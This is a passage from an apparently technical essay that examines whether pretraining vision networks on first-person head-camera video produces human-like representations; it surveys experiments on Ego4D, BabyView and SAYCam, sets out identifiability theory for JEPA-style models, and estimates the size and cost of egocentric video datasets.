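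Aubret, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic version of this example in *Learning Object Semantic Similarity with Self-Supervision*. They assigned 80 kinds of object to eight settings, such as a kitchen, a bedroom and a garage, and strung together short clips of single objects. When only one in ten transitions between clips led to a different setting, the representations in the network's top layer formed eight clusters, one for each setting. The clusters disappeared when every transition led to a different setting. Assigning the objects to settings at random weakened the clustering only slightly, so the order of the clips could produce it even without matching backgrounds.

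The pairs in this experiment were at most two frames apart, so grouping by setting does not require long gaps. Occasional glances from one object to another are enough if both are usually in the same room. The result also depended on the layer. The encoder's output was best for recognising a particular object, the layer above it for recognising the category, and the top layer for recognising the setting. Aubret and colleagues also trained the main model on category labels so that different cups would have similar representations. A version without labels showed a similar pattern across layers.

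People also group things by setting. Aubret and colleagues point out that forks and plates seem similar partly because we see them together. Grouping the knife with the bread can therefore be humanlike, but a robot that has to keep blades away from children needs to group the knife with other blades.

The time gap between views also matters for predictive networks. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which a JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the fast-moving ball. The paper explains that whether a feature counts as slow depends on the time step, so a network can keep a feature at one time step and drop it at another.

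In one finding, a small pattern held fixed throughout each sequence took over most of a JEPA's representation. Head-camera footage has many such patterns, including a smudge on the lens, the distortion of a particular camera and the wearer's sleeves, and they remain in the footage longer than any object or room. A contrastive network whose negatives all come from other recordings could use these patterns to match frames without learning much about the scene. Taking some negatives from the same recording would make that shortcut less useful.

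### From human views to human concepts

A person's visual experience is itself a view scheme, because eye and body movements determine the order in which they see things. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe giving similar representations to inputs close in time as a key principle of biological learning. The case for pretraining on first-person video rests on the further inference that, if a head camera records nearly the same sequence of sights, a network that learns to match sights close together in time should end up with the same latents as a person.

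If the inference works, the network and the person retain the same information, but they may still arrange it differently. *Social-JEPA* (2026) notes that independently trained JEPAs can reach representations that differ by a linear transformation, because the prediction loss is nearly the same for both. Such a transformation can stretch some directions more than others and so change which objects are represented as most alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues' probe also applies a linear transformation, but it uses human choices to find the right one. First-person video might therefore supply the information, while human judgements are still needed to arrange it as people do.

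A head camera may also fail to reproduce a person's view scheme. People move their eyes about three times a second. Someone at a worktop may look from a knife to the bread while their head stays still, so the camera records two nearly identical views. Only a small part of Ego4D has gaze records, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues used a model trained on that part to estimate where most of the wearers were looking.

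First-person video records neither touch nor intention. A person who picks up a knife feels its weight and edge while looking at it, and knows what she is about to do with it. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) argues that a network can predict accurately without recovering the causes behind what it sees, and that knowing the actions can help it recover them. Levy and colleagues likewise suggest that giving a JEPA the agent's actions favours features that the agent affects. A network trained on video alone must infer the actions from how the hands and camera move, and may therefore put less emphasis on what a person can move, open or cut.

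People may also be born with biases that no footage conveys. Such biases could matter even under the theorem, since two learners can extract the same content and arrange it differently. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raised a similar worry about shared genetic design.

Experience may account for much of how infants come to see the parts of a thing as one object. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that infants learn this ability, with the first signs appearing at around two months and the ability becoming robust by four. An important cue seems to be that the parts move together.

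Liang and colleagues used the same cue to train encoders on driving videos. They estimated how each pixel moved, grouped neighbouring pixels that moved alike, and trained the encoder to give pixels similar representations within a group and different ones across groups. The features separated individual objects, whereas those of DINO and CLIP mostly reflected categories. The tests measured depth estimation and object detection, so they do not show that the encoder's representations match people's. But they suggest that matching whole frames may waste a signal that infants use. Head-camera video contains plenty of that signal, because things at different distances shift by different amounts whenever the wearer moves.

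### Models that do not contrast pairs

Many current video models predict the features of a hidden part of a clip or generate pixels, rather than learning contrastively. The theory has begun to cover the feature-predicting models. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a method called LeJEPA, which pulls the representations of related views together and makes the representations as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They prove that if the latents are also independent and Gaussian, the best encoder recovers all of them up to a rotation or reflection.

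The proof depends on how strongly the two views correlate. Let ρ be the correlation of each latent across a pair. One number in the representation may combine a linear function of the latents with quadratic, cubic and higher parts, which make up shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of its variation. Its correlation across the pair is then:

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Since ρ lies between 0 and 1, this is highest when the function is entirely linear. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function reaches 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic reaches 0.855. Training therefore penalises any nonlinear distortion of the latents.

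This is a stronger result than recovery up to an arbitrary invertible function. Rotations and reflections leave cosine similarities unchanged, so two encoders that both met the conditions would give the same answers in the odd-one-out task. People might still answer differently, because the method gives every latent the same variance, whereas a person may care much more about whether something has a blade than about where it is usually kept.

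The Gaussian condition is a serious restriction. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds whose latents change independently and with random noise, the guarantee of linear recovery holds only for Gaussian ones. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) finds that the result does not carry over in general to latents that lie on circles and spheres, such as rotations and viewing directions, which are among the things that change most in head-camera video.

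A robot-arm experiment raises a more direct problem for the proposal. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew pairs of joint positions at random from a Gaussian distribution, the encoder recovered the positions with an R² of up to 0.95. When the pairs came from an arm pursuing goals, the true positions explained at most half of the variation in the representation. Several assumptions failed at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having goals. But they advise collecting data that resembles a random walk. Footage of a person making breakfast does not resemble one, and the purposeful behaviour that makes first-person footage seem human also puts it outside the conditions of the theorem.

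The proof has two further limits when applied to working models. First, most JEPAs use a predictor to forecast one representation from another, but LeJEPA has none. Adding one barely changed recovery in a test with eight latents, but the theorem does not cover nonlinear predictors. Second, the rotation can mix latents that the proposal needs to keep apart. *DSReg* (2026) notes that a JEPA on its own does not recover individual latents. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction alone can fail to separate what stays the same from what changes.

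Hua and colleagues separate content from style by adding matched pairs, such as views of a robot in the same state under different lighting. In their Gaussian setting, the method provably works if the pairs vary in every direction that counts as style. If viewpoint and lighting always change together in a fixed way, some combination of the two never changes, and the network can wrongly treat it as content. Head-camera pairs could have this problem, because leaning over a worktop often moves the head and its shadow together. The choice of pairs therefore matters even for a network that learns mainly by prediction.

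A network trained by prediction also need not discard everything that differs within a pair. Levy and colleagues show that, in theory, a JEPA with limited space favours the set of features whose present values give the most information about that set's next values. In their example, a traffic light that changes unpredictably isn't worth encoding on its own, but its present colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. In tests on simple image sequences, unpredictable features became easier to recover as they became more useful for predicting others. A predictive network might therefore learn more than a contrastive one about what starts and stops an event.

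Models trained to generate pixels, by contrast, are pushed to encode pose and lighting, because they need both to draw a frame. Hua and colleagues show why we can't infer how a model organises its latents from the quality of its pictures. A model could store c + s² in place of the content c and still draw every picture correctly, as long as it also stored the style s. Two scenes with the same content, 2, but different styles, 1 and 2, would then have different content values, 3 and 6.

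Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a generative model fitted to pairs can recover content, but their model has the division into content and style built in. They also warned in 2021 that such models scale poorly to complex images. *Var-JEPA* (2026) connects the two families by rewriting a JEPA as a probabilistic model that also reconstructs its input, though a link between training objectives does not by itself show which latents a model recovers. A general-purpose video generator does not have to treat any part of a scene as shared content, so these results give little reason to expect that training one on first-person footage would produce human-like groupings.

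## What models trained on first-person video learn

Several groups have trained networks on head-camera footage. Their experiments are the closest tests so far of the second premise, that first-person video makes a network's concepts more like human ones. A convincing test would compare the network with people, because a network can get better at recognising mugs and still sort them in a way that no person would. It would also compare the network with a copy trained on other footage, because web video might make its concepts just as human-like. Most of the experiments make only one of these comparisons, and some make neither.

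### Objects

People see sharply only within a few degrees of the point they are looking at, whereas a head camera records the whole scene in detail. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tried to correct for this by cropping each video frame to a square around the wearer's point of gaze. They used 64 million frames, taken at five per second from about 3,600 hours of Ego4D. The point of gaze was estimated for all but 45 hours of the footage. A typical square was 224 pixels wide in a frame of 540 by 540, so it kept about 17% of the picture.

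The group then trained contrastive networks to match squares from frames up to one or three seconds apart. They used two designs, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The baseline networks received whole frames and matched only altered copies of the same frame. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes on each network.

| Task | ResNet-50, baseline | ResNet-50, gaze and time | ViT, baseline | ViT, gaze and time |
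|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular objects | 59.0 | 67.0 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Fine categories, such as car models | 33.8 | 38.4 | 50.6 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 49.9 |
| Scenes | 43.0 | 43.0 | 44.5 | 39.8 |

The largest gains were in recognising a particular object from a new angle or against a new background, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. We would expect this from temporal slowness, because frames a second apart usually show the same mug and rarely show two different mugs. The ViT got worse at recognising scenes, but scene accuracy rose steadily as the researchers enlarged the squares to include more of the room.

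All of these are measures of capability, since linear probes don't show which things a network treats as alike.

Another experiment, slightly more relevant to human concepts, tested the networks on photos with either the background or the main object removed. Networks trained on medium-sized squares relied more on the object and less on the background. This might matter for safety, as with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But nobody tested people on the same photos, so we don't know whether the networks now depend on backgrounds about as much as people do.

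Following the wearer's gaze contributed only part of the gain. ResNet-50 recognised particular objects 62.8% of the time when it learned from squares cut from the middle of every frame, and 67.0% when the squares followed the estimated gaze. Using an older program that picks out visually striking parts of an image to choose the squares gave 65.9%, about three quarters of the improvement. With the ViT, gaze added one percentage point. On broad categories, it added less than half a point for either design. Someone collecting footage for pretraining could probably do without eye trackers and lose little accuracy.

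Restricting each pair to a single fixation, a period when the gaze hardly moves, improved object recognition further. A likely reason is that fewer pairs then combine views of different objects, such as a knife and the bread.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues did look at how their networks arrange objects relative to one another, but they did not compare the arrangement with human judgements. They counted how often two kinds of object appear together in COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and used an algorithm to turn the counts into a list of numbers for each object. They then computed the CKA between those lists and the networks' representations of THINGS photos. For the ViT, the scores separate the effect of cropping from the effect of matching frames over time:

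| | Matches copies of one frame | Matches frames seconds apart |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 0.453 | 0.487 |
| Square around the gaze | 0.406 | 0.481 |

Cropping the frame around the wearer's gaze is the part of the method that most resembles the human eye, but it slightly lowers the score, because a square around a knife, for example, often leaves out the bread. Matching frames over time recovers most of the loss, because the wearer soon looks at the bread too. The network that received the whole frame still scored highest, as it did with ResNet-50.

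A higher score against COCO is not clear evidence that a network is more human-like, because a network that sorted objects only by the room they are kept in could score very well. The researchers had already run the THINGS photos through their networks, so they could have tested similarity to humans directly by comparing the results with the millions of odd-one-out choices that people have made about the same objects.

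Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used far less footage in *Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric Video*, training mainly on one 65-minute walk through Zurich. Their system, EgoViT, proposes candidate objects in each frame, tracks them over time, and discards matches that look unreliable, for instance because something has passed in front of the object. It improved on earlier self-supervised methods by 8.0% at locating objects without labels and by 4.8% at dividing an image into labelled regions. EgoViT was also trained to match the depth estimates of an existing model, so it indirectly drew on much more data than the one walk.

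People marked the objects in the test images, so these scores measure how closely a network matches human judgments about where one object ends and another begins. A high score is some evidence of a human-like concept of "object", but not of "mug" or "knife".

### Do different lives produce the same model?

If experience shapes concepts, networks trained on footage from different people might learn different concepts. In *Unique Lives, Shared World*, Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network on each of 20 "lives", where a life is a set of first-person video from one person. Eight lives were recorded in people's kitchens and averaged four hours each, eight were hour-long walks through different cities, and four came from people who recorded at least 30 hours over a week.

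Each network received one view of a scene together with a second view that was mostly hidden, and had to fill in the hidden patches. To do this well, it needs to work out which parts of the two views correspond. Han and colleagues therefore compared networks by the correspondences they find. For each patch in one image, they listed the k patches in the other image to which each network gives the most weight, and calculated:

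agreement = (number of patches on both lists) / k

If k is 10 and two networks have six patches in common for a patch on the handle of a mug, their agreement for that patch is 0.6. The Correspondence Alignment Score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average agreement over all patches in 3,000 pairs of test images.

The researchers compared each network with a published one trained on a varied mixture of real and computer-generated images. Agreement was strong after training on about 30 minutes of city walking, one hour of the week-long recordings or two hours of kitchen footage. Training on control videos produced almost no agreement. The four controls were a screen recording of a tutorial on the typesetting program LaTeX, a fixed camera in a room, a surveillance camera over a street, and a recording of the video game Minecraft. Networks trained on footage of different lives also agreed with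 each other, especially when the footage came from similar places. Kitchen networks, for example, agreed most with other kitchen networks.

Han and colleagues conclude that the first-person perspective, with its typical motion and interaction, is essential. I don't think their controls support that. Two of the control cameras never moved, and the researchers note that the task becomes trivial when both views are the same. The LaTeX tutorial doesn't show a three-dimensional scene. Only Minecraft has a camera moving through a world, and players usually see that world in first person. The Minecraft control still failed, perhaps because the game's blocky graphics look so unlike photographs.

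The most informative comparison is with Kinetics-400, a collection of short web clips of human actions, mostly filmed from a third-person view. Networks trained on it set the upper limit for agreement in this study. When Han and colleagues tested how well networks supported depth estimation, training on 30 hours of video from one person's week worked roughly as well as training on 30 hours of Kinetics for one set of indoor images, but Kinetics worked better for a more varied set. The successful videos all show a changing view of a real, three-dimensional world, which head-mounted cameras and many others can record.

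The score compares networks only with other networks, so it doesn't measure how similar they are to people. It also measures geometry, and a network could match the handle of a mug perfectly across two photos without representing that mug as similar to any other mug. The natural abstraction hypothesis would most lead us to expect learners to agree about spatial layout, but the kitchen networks' greater agreement with each other suggests that the setting still affects what networks learn. This is compatible with the partial convergence that the proposal needs, but it doesn't show that networks converge on human categories.

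The same study also compared three ways of pairing images from the same head-camera recordings of kitchens: altering a single frame, taking frames close together in time, and using the camera's position to find frames that show the same place. Combining closeness in time with overlap in space gave the best depth estimates. The pairing method therefore affects what a network learns from the same footage.

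### A world model trained on children's footage

The most impressive results from first-person video come from Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained their Zero-shot World Model on BabyView, 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by 34 children aged roughly five months to five years. The model receives one complete frame and 10% of the patches from a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The complete frame shows what everything looks like, so the model has to use the few patches from the second frame to infer how things have moved.

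This lets researchers use the trained network to predict the effects of hypothetical changes. To find an object in a photo, they shift one small patch of the photo and compute what else the network predicts will move. If they shift a patch on a mug's handle and the network predicts that the whole mug will move but the table won't, the predicted motion outlines the mug. They call the method zero-shot because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

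The network trained on child footage judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human labels, but not as well as SAM2, which learned from a very large number of human annotations. In a test with a hand moving one or two objects, it scored close to 100% in almost every category. The categories included whether an object holds together when pushed and whether something falls or moves when its support does.

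Aw and colleagues tested how much the footage mattered by training the same architecture on about 670 hours of Kinetics and on a mixture of about 7,000 hours from many sources. The network trained on children's footage kept most of the performance of the versions trained on these more varied collections. This is encouraging for training on head-camera footage, which tends to be repetitive, blurred and full of obstructions. But it doesn't support the second premise, which would require the children's footage to produce something human-like that Kinetics does not.

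The researchers also trained a version on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It performed about as well as the main network on most tasks. They then showed the network each of that child's clips only once, roughly in order of age, shuffling them only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Performance stayed about the same. One child's surroundings seem varied enough for a network to learn about motion, depth and object boundaries, at least with this method.

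#### Where the concept of an object comes from

In the test images, an object is any distinct, bounded thing, and a network that finds such things seems to share one very general human concept. But Aw and colleagues' method for extracting objects builds in part of that concept, because they defined an object as whatever moves together and wrote a procedure to extract such groups. They acknowledge this and suggest that evolution may have given infants similar fixed procedures, with the content learned from experience.

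The researchers also tried a more ordinary method of reading out objects from the same network, comparing its representations of different patches. With this method, the network was worse at outlining objects than DINOv3, a self-supervised image encoder. How well the network outlined objects thus depended on both its training and the procedure for extracting the answer. A robot that simply used the network's representations might therefore lack the concept of an object that the researchers can extract from the network.

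Aw and colleagues say that their work doesn't address how named categories of objects, relationships and activities develop. The network can find the boundary between a knife and a chopping board without any grouping that corresponds to "knife".

#### Likeness to the brain

The study includes one measure of how closely the network resembles people. The researchers fitted linear models to predict brain activity from a network's representations, using brain scans of people looking at photographs and recordings from macaques. The child-trained network predicted activity well, with its early layers matching early visual areas and its deeper layers matching later ones.

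They then measured how the fit changed when a network learned from BabyView instead of its usual training data. In higher visual areas, the fit fell by about 2% for the Zero-shot World Model and by 10.4% for V-JEPA 2, Meta's JEPA for video. For V-JEPA 2, the drop grew from 3.4% in the first visual area of the human brain to 16.2% in the highest areas tested, where Hebart and colleagues found that brain activity best matches people's similarity judgements.

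Switching to first-person video made the networks less like brains, which appears to count against the second premise. However, V-JEPA 2 normally trains on more than a million hours of video, so the drop in similarity could come from having less data. The footage also came from children, while the brain scans were not of infants learning to see. The result at least shows that a first-person view does not make up for a large reduction in the quantity and variety of video.

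### Physical events

Other networks have learned much less about physics from children's footage. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier V-JEPA network on SAYCam, 472 hours of head-camera video from three children. They tested it on IntPhys2, a set of paired computer-generated videos. One video in each pair shows something possible and the other shows something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Psychologists run similar tests on infants and measure how long they look. Researchers testing a network measure its prediction error, which they call surprise, and count an answer as correct if the error is larger for the impossible video.

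| Viewer | Training video | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same children's footage | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of web tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the web | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Random guessing gives a score of 50%. The human score comes from the earlier study that introduced the test, and it makes this one of the few direct comparisons between people and networks trained on first-person footage. All the networks scored far below people, and neither the viewpoint nor several thousand times as much video made a noticeable difference. But because every network scored close to chance, we can't tell from this test which kind of footage is better.

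The high physics scores that Aw and colleagues report are consistent with this. Their test covers two frames less than half a second apart and leaves out object permanence, the idea that things continue to exist while out of sight. It also counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame was, so the network only has to do better than predicting no change.

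On that easier test, the usual version of V-JEPA 2 and the Zero-shot World Model trained on BabyView both scored close to 100% in most categories, but V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did not. Since the two BabyView models were trained on the same footage, this suggests that the training task caused the difference between them. Su and colleagues suspect that a record of the children's own actions would also help.

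#### Surprise in the wrong place

A network can also answer such tests correctly for the wrong reason. If a ball disappears in the middle of the screen, the network's prediction error should rise there. Researchers usually average the error over the whole video, so a flicker in the corner can produce the right answer. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked when and where each impossible event becomes visible and measured the error there separately.

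Early in its training on BabyView, a V-JEPA network was tested on 150 pairs of videos, with its surprise measured by local error and by overall error. The local error gave the right answer on 71 pairs and the overall error on 66, both slightly worse than guessing. Both measures were right on 47 pairs and wrong on 60. They disagreed on the other 43 pairs (28.7%). Of these, the local error was right on 24 and the overall error on 19.

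Further training changed the size of the local signal more than its accuracy. On pairs that both measures got right, the difference in error between the impossible and possible event grew during training at the place where the event happened. But accuracy on these videos was still near 50% at the end of training. On another set, it rose from about 50% to the mid-50s. The two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs both before and after training, so their agreement doesn't show that a network understands the event.

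On videos that test whether objects move along continuous paths, the SAYCam network, which was trained on children's footage, was right about 80% of the time by the usual measure, overall error, but only 54% of the time by the error at the event. A V-JEPA network trained on millions of web and other videos scored about 68% by overall error and 73% by the error at the event. The SAYCam network therefore seems to have the more human expectation when judged by overall error but the less human one when judged by the error at the event, though the two networks differ in many ways besides their footage.

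### Actions

In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) also tested people and a model on the same first-person clips. They cropped 36 short videos of kitchen tasks, such as pouring and washing, into smaller and smaller pieces and asked more than 3,000 people online to name the action. They kept cropping until fewer than half of the viewers could recognise the action in any of the next smaller pieces.

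At that boundary, human accuracy fell by an average of 37 percentage points, while the model's confidence in the right answer hardly changed. The researchers see this as a basic difference in how people and the model recognise actions. But part of the difference follows from the method. They chose each boundary as the point where people began to fail, so human accuracy had to fall there. If they had chosen the points where the model failed, the model would have shown the sharp drop. The comparison also uses different measures, the share of people who answered correctly and the model's confidence.

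The contents of the crops are better evidence. When people stopped recognising an action, the latest crop had removed an average of 24% of the handled object's original area. For the model, the average loss was 14.4% when it began to fail and 13.7% when it continued to succeed, so losing part of the object made little difference, and the model depended much more on the surroundings. In one video of someone putting something down, the model still gave the right answer when only 3% of the object and less than 1% of the hand remained but most of the nearby objects were in view. When a different crop kept nearly all of the object but removed 96% of the surroundings, the model wrongly answered "close".

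The model was less sensitive to the order of events than one might hope, given that first-person video is supposed to improve concepts of events. The researchers cut clips into five blocks and shuffled the blocks. For washing, cutting and peeling, the model became more confident on 60% of the clips after shuffling, whereas human recognition improved on 12%. Overall, people recognised 129 of the 474 shuffled clips, and the model recognised 48.

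This study directly tests how closely a model resembles people, but it doesn't test first-person pretraining. The model used a frozen image encoder trained on captioned web pictures, and only a small network added on top learned from first-person video, using 67,179 labelled kitchen clips. The study shows that adding first-person video at this late stage can produce a working action recogniser that relies more on the sink and the worktop than on the hands. It covers only one model and one kind of setting, and nobody has yet given the same crops to a network that learned from first-person video from the start.

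### An earlier result with curated video

The best-known report that video makes representations more human-like is *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2023), which did not rely on head-camera footage. Parthasarathy and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing ordinary videos, trained a contrastive network on them, and reported strong agreement between its predictions and human judgements. The conclusion in their title is close to the one that proponents of first-person pretraining hope to reach, but they selected their videos carefully instead of using everything a continuously running camera recorded.

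Research since then has moved towards more natural footage, but it has mostly measured capability or agreement between networks instead of agreement with human judgements. The 2023 result therefore remains a reason to think that video can help, and to suspect that much of the benefit depends on which videos are chosen.

### Viewpoint, motion, curation and objective

A network trained on head-camera video can differ from one trained on web photos in at least four ways. Its frames come from a person's viewpoint, they show motion, nobody has selected them for being clear or typical, and its training task may use their order or timing. Any of these differences could explain an advantage for the head-camera network.

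The training objective has the clearest effect so far, because several experiments change it while keeping the footage fixed. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames instead of showing one frame in full, the network did substantially worse at motion, depth and outlining objects. Matching frames over time also raised the co-occurrence score of the ViT trained on gaze crops. Engineers could make the same changes when training on any other video.

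Camera motion also seems to matter, although the failure of training on video from the two fixed cameras in the single-life study is weak evidence for this. A person's head is only one way to move a camera, and Liang and colleagues got good results with cameras on cars.

The effect of curation is harder to separate from that of variety. Kinetics clips are short, come from many places and show recognisable activities, while a child's recordings repeatedly show the same few rooms. Aw and colleagues note that earlier self-supervised methods do much worse on children's footage than on curated image collections such as ImageNet. The drop is much smaller for their own method. Poor results from raw footage may therefore be due as much to older training methods as to the footage, and a better objective could make careful selection less necessary.

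There is very little evidence about the effect of viewpoint itself. The closest comparisons set BabyView against Kinetics, SAYCam against web tutorials, and a week of one person's video against an equal amount of Kinetics. First-person footage had no clear advantage in any of them. But they measured capability or agreement between networks, and viewpoint could change which things a network treats as alike without making it better at judging depth. The sources also differed in variety, picture quality and usually length.

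No published study appears to have trained the same network on matched first-person and third-person video and compared the resulting models with human judgements. Researchers could film people in kitchens and workshops with three cameras at once: one on the wearer's head, one on a tripod and one carried by a second person. They could then train a separate copy of the network on each camera's video, using equal amounts of video and the same objective. A difference between the tripod and carried-camera copies would mostly reflect camera motion. If the head-camera copy still produced more human-like groupings than the carried-camera copy, that would be evidence that the wearer's viewpoint contributes. To study curation, researchers could also train a copy on only the clearest frames from each recording.

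The choice of human test would matter as much as the cameras. The odd-one-out task with THINGS photos would cover only ordinary objects seen clearly, so researchers would have to collect new human judgements about awkward views and about the categories based on bodies and tasks where the proposal predicts the largest differences.

An easier first step would be to test the BabyView and Kinetics versions of the Zero-shot World Model, which share an architecture and an objective, on the existing odd-one-out task. If the Kinetics version matched people's choices just as often, the case for first-person video would look weaker, at least for common objects. If the BabyView version matched them more often, the children's homes or toys could still explain the difference, and finding out would require the matched cameras.

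## How much first-person video exists and what more of it buys

The proposal's third premise is that people can collect first-person video in enough quantity and variety to pretrain a serious model. Quantity alone is no longer much of an obstacle. The Ego4D teams took two years to gather 3,670 hours. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang reports for CNN that Micro1, a Californian company, receives more than 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people who film their housework. At that rate, it collects as much video as the Ego4D teams did in less than a day.

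Robot makers drive most of this growth. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model for robots on 44,711 hours of video, nearly all of it crowdsourced. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) used 30,012 hours from the supplier Mecka, and puts the training data of another robot model, *Being-H0.7* (2026), at 200,000 hours. Build AI's free-to-use *Egocentric-100K* holds 100,405 hours of factory work.

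NVIDIA reports 20,854 hours of first-person video for GR00T N1.7, one of its models for controlling robots. The successor, GR00T 2, was trained on 402,730 hours that people filmed at work, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) and *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). Dyna Robotics (2026) claims more than a million hours for its model DYNA-2. The retailer JD plans to gather the most, 10 million hours in two years with up to 600,000 people taking part, according to 易 (2026) in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

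A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 12 × 365 × 5 = 21,900 waking hours by age five. The table uses this total as its unit.

| Corpus | Hours | Childhoods to age five | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 0.17 | Its creators |
| Mecka footage | 30,012 | 1.4 | Dong and colleagues |
| DreamDojo | 44,711 | 2.0 | Gao and colleagues |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 4.6 | Build AI's dataset page |
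| Being-H0.7 | 200,000 | 9.1 | Dong and colleagues |
| GR00T 2 | 402,730 | 18 | Press reports of NVIDIA's figure |
| DYNA-2 | Over 1,000,000 | 46 | Company press release |
| JD's plan | 10,000,000 | 457 | Press report of a target |

The largest first-person video datasets are now comparable in size to the web video used to train current models. Meta's V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, mostly from the web, and The Robot Report says NVIDIA's Cosmos models trained on "millions of hours" of real-world data.

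The companies' totals are not all comparable, because hours can be counted at different stages. 易 explains that the hours a worker records, the hours a platform approves and the hours a customer finally accepts often differ. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai claims more than a million recorded hours for its platform's first month of testing. *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a blog post from Labellerr, which sells data services, says that Build AI released another million hours in April 2026.

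### Many short clips are not one life

Dyna Robotics describes its million hours of video as roughly 170 years of continuous waking experience. The arithmetic is right at about 16 waking hours a day, but the footage comes from many people, and in the corpora that publish the details, each person contributes very little.

The Mecka footage consists of 1.15 million clips, averaging 94 seconds, from 14,019 people. That is about two hours per person on average, but the median contributor supplied only 19 clips, or about half an hour, while the top 1% supplied 17% of all clips. Egocentric-100K has about seven hours per worker, in clips with a median length of three minutes. Even JD's 10 million hours would come to only 17 hours per person if all 600,000 people took part. Micro1's contributors each film about 40 hours a month, so a year of their footage would include far more video per person than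 any of these datasets, but they film only chores.

For some concepts, the length of each recording hardly matters. A network that learns by matching frames a second apart can match them equally well in a 94-second clip or a recording of a whole childhood. In the experiments on children's footage, neither the number of children nor the order of the clips made much difference.

Short clips are a bigger problem for anything that takes longer than the clip. Dough rises over an hour and washing dries over an afternoon, so a 94-second clip can show the beginning or the end but not the change. A person also knows that the mug on the desk was in the dishwasher this morning, but the clips seldom follow a mug for that long. Someone *making lunch* or *tidying up* experiences it as one event, but a corpus of short tasks may divide it where the collection company chose. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection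 of skilled work, goes a little way towards covering longer events, with episodes that last minutes.

### What a million hours costs

The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* quotes Manish Agarwal, whose company Humyn Labs prepares such data, as saying that the price of raw footage fell from US$6–10 an hour to US$2–3 within a year. Yang reports wages of US$5–20 an hour, depending on the region.

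Buyers can't use everything they receive. Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the data company Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the submitted footage is usable. Albert Causo of Hand Plus Robotics is much more pessimistic, and argued in The Business Times that an hour of raw footage may contain five useful minutes or less. The cost of the footage is then:

cost = usable hours wanted × price per recorded hour / share usable

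If each recorded hour costs US$2 and half of the footage is usable, a million usable hours cost 1,000,000 × 2 / 0.5 = US$4 million. The same calculation gives the figures for the other combinations.

| Price per recorded hour | All usable | Half usable | Five minutes per hour usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US$2–3, raw footage | US$2–3 million | US$4–6 million | US$24–36 million |
| US$5–20, wages | US$5–20 million | US$10–40 million | US$60–240 million |

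Chinese prices fall inside this range. 易 found that footage from portable cameras sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so a million hours would cost 100 to 300 million yuan, or about US$14 to 43 million at seven yuan to the dollar. Those prices have to cover some of the screening, labelling and equipment as well as the recording.

None of these estimates includes the computers needed for training. Storage is a minor expense by comparison. Egocentric-100K takes up 24.79 terabytes, so a million hours in the same format would need about 247. However, the video is only 456 by 256 pixels, so a mug across a room would take up few of them.

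A research group might not need to buy any footage at first. Build AI's 100,405 hours have an open licence, and Infobae reports that NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of its own footage for commercial and non-commercial use. Together the two datasets hold about 200,000 hours, equivalent to nine childhoods.

"Usable" here means usable for teaching robots, which is not quite what the proposal needs. Causo's estimate is so low because he thinks robots use vision mostly to locate an object, work out how to approach it and check whether the task is done. MyRobin, a Jakarta company that supplies footage, checks recordings for hand visibility and idle time, and may ask workers to refilm rejected videos. But a person walking to the cupboard with empty hands sees the mugs from several distances and angles, and an encoder could learn from that. Much of the footage that robot companies reject might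 be useful for the proposal, if it has been kept.

### Hands and objects in the 30,000-hour study

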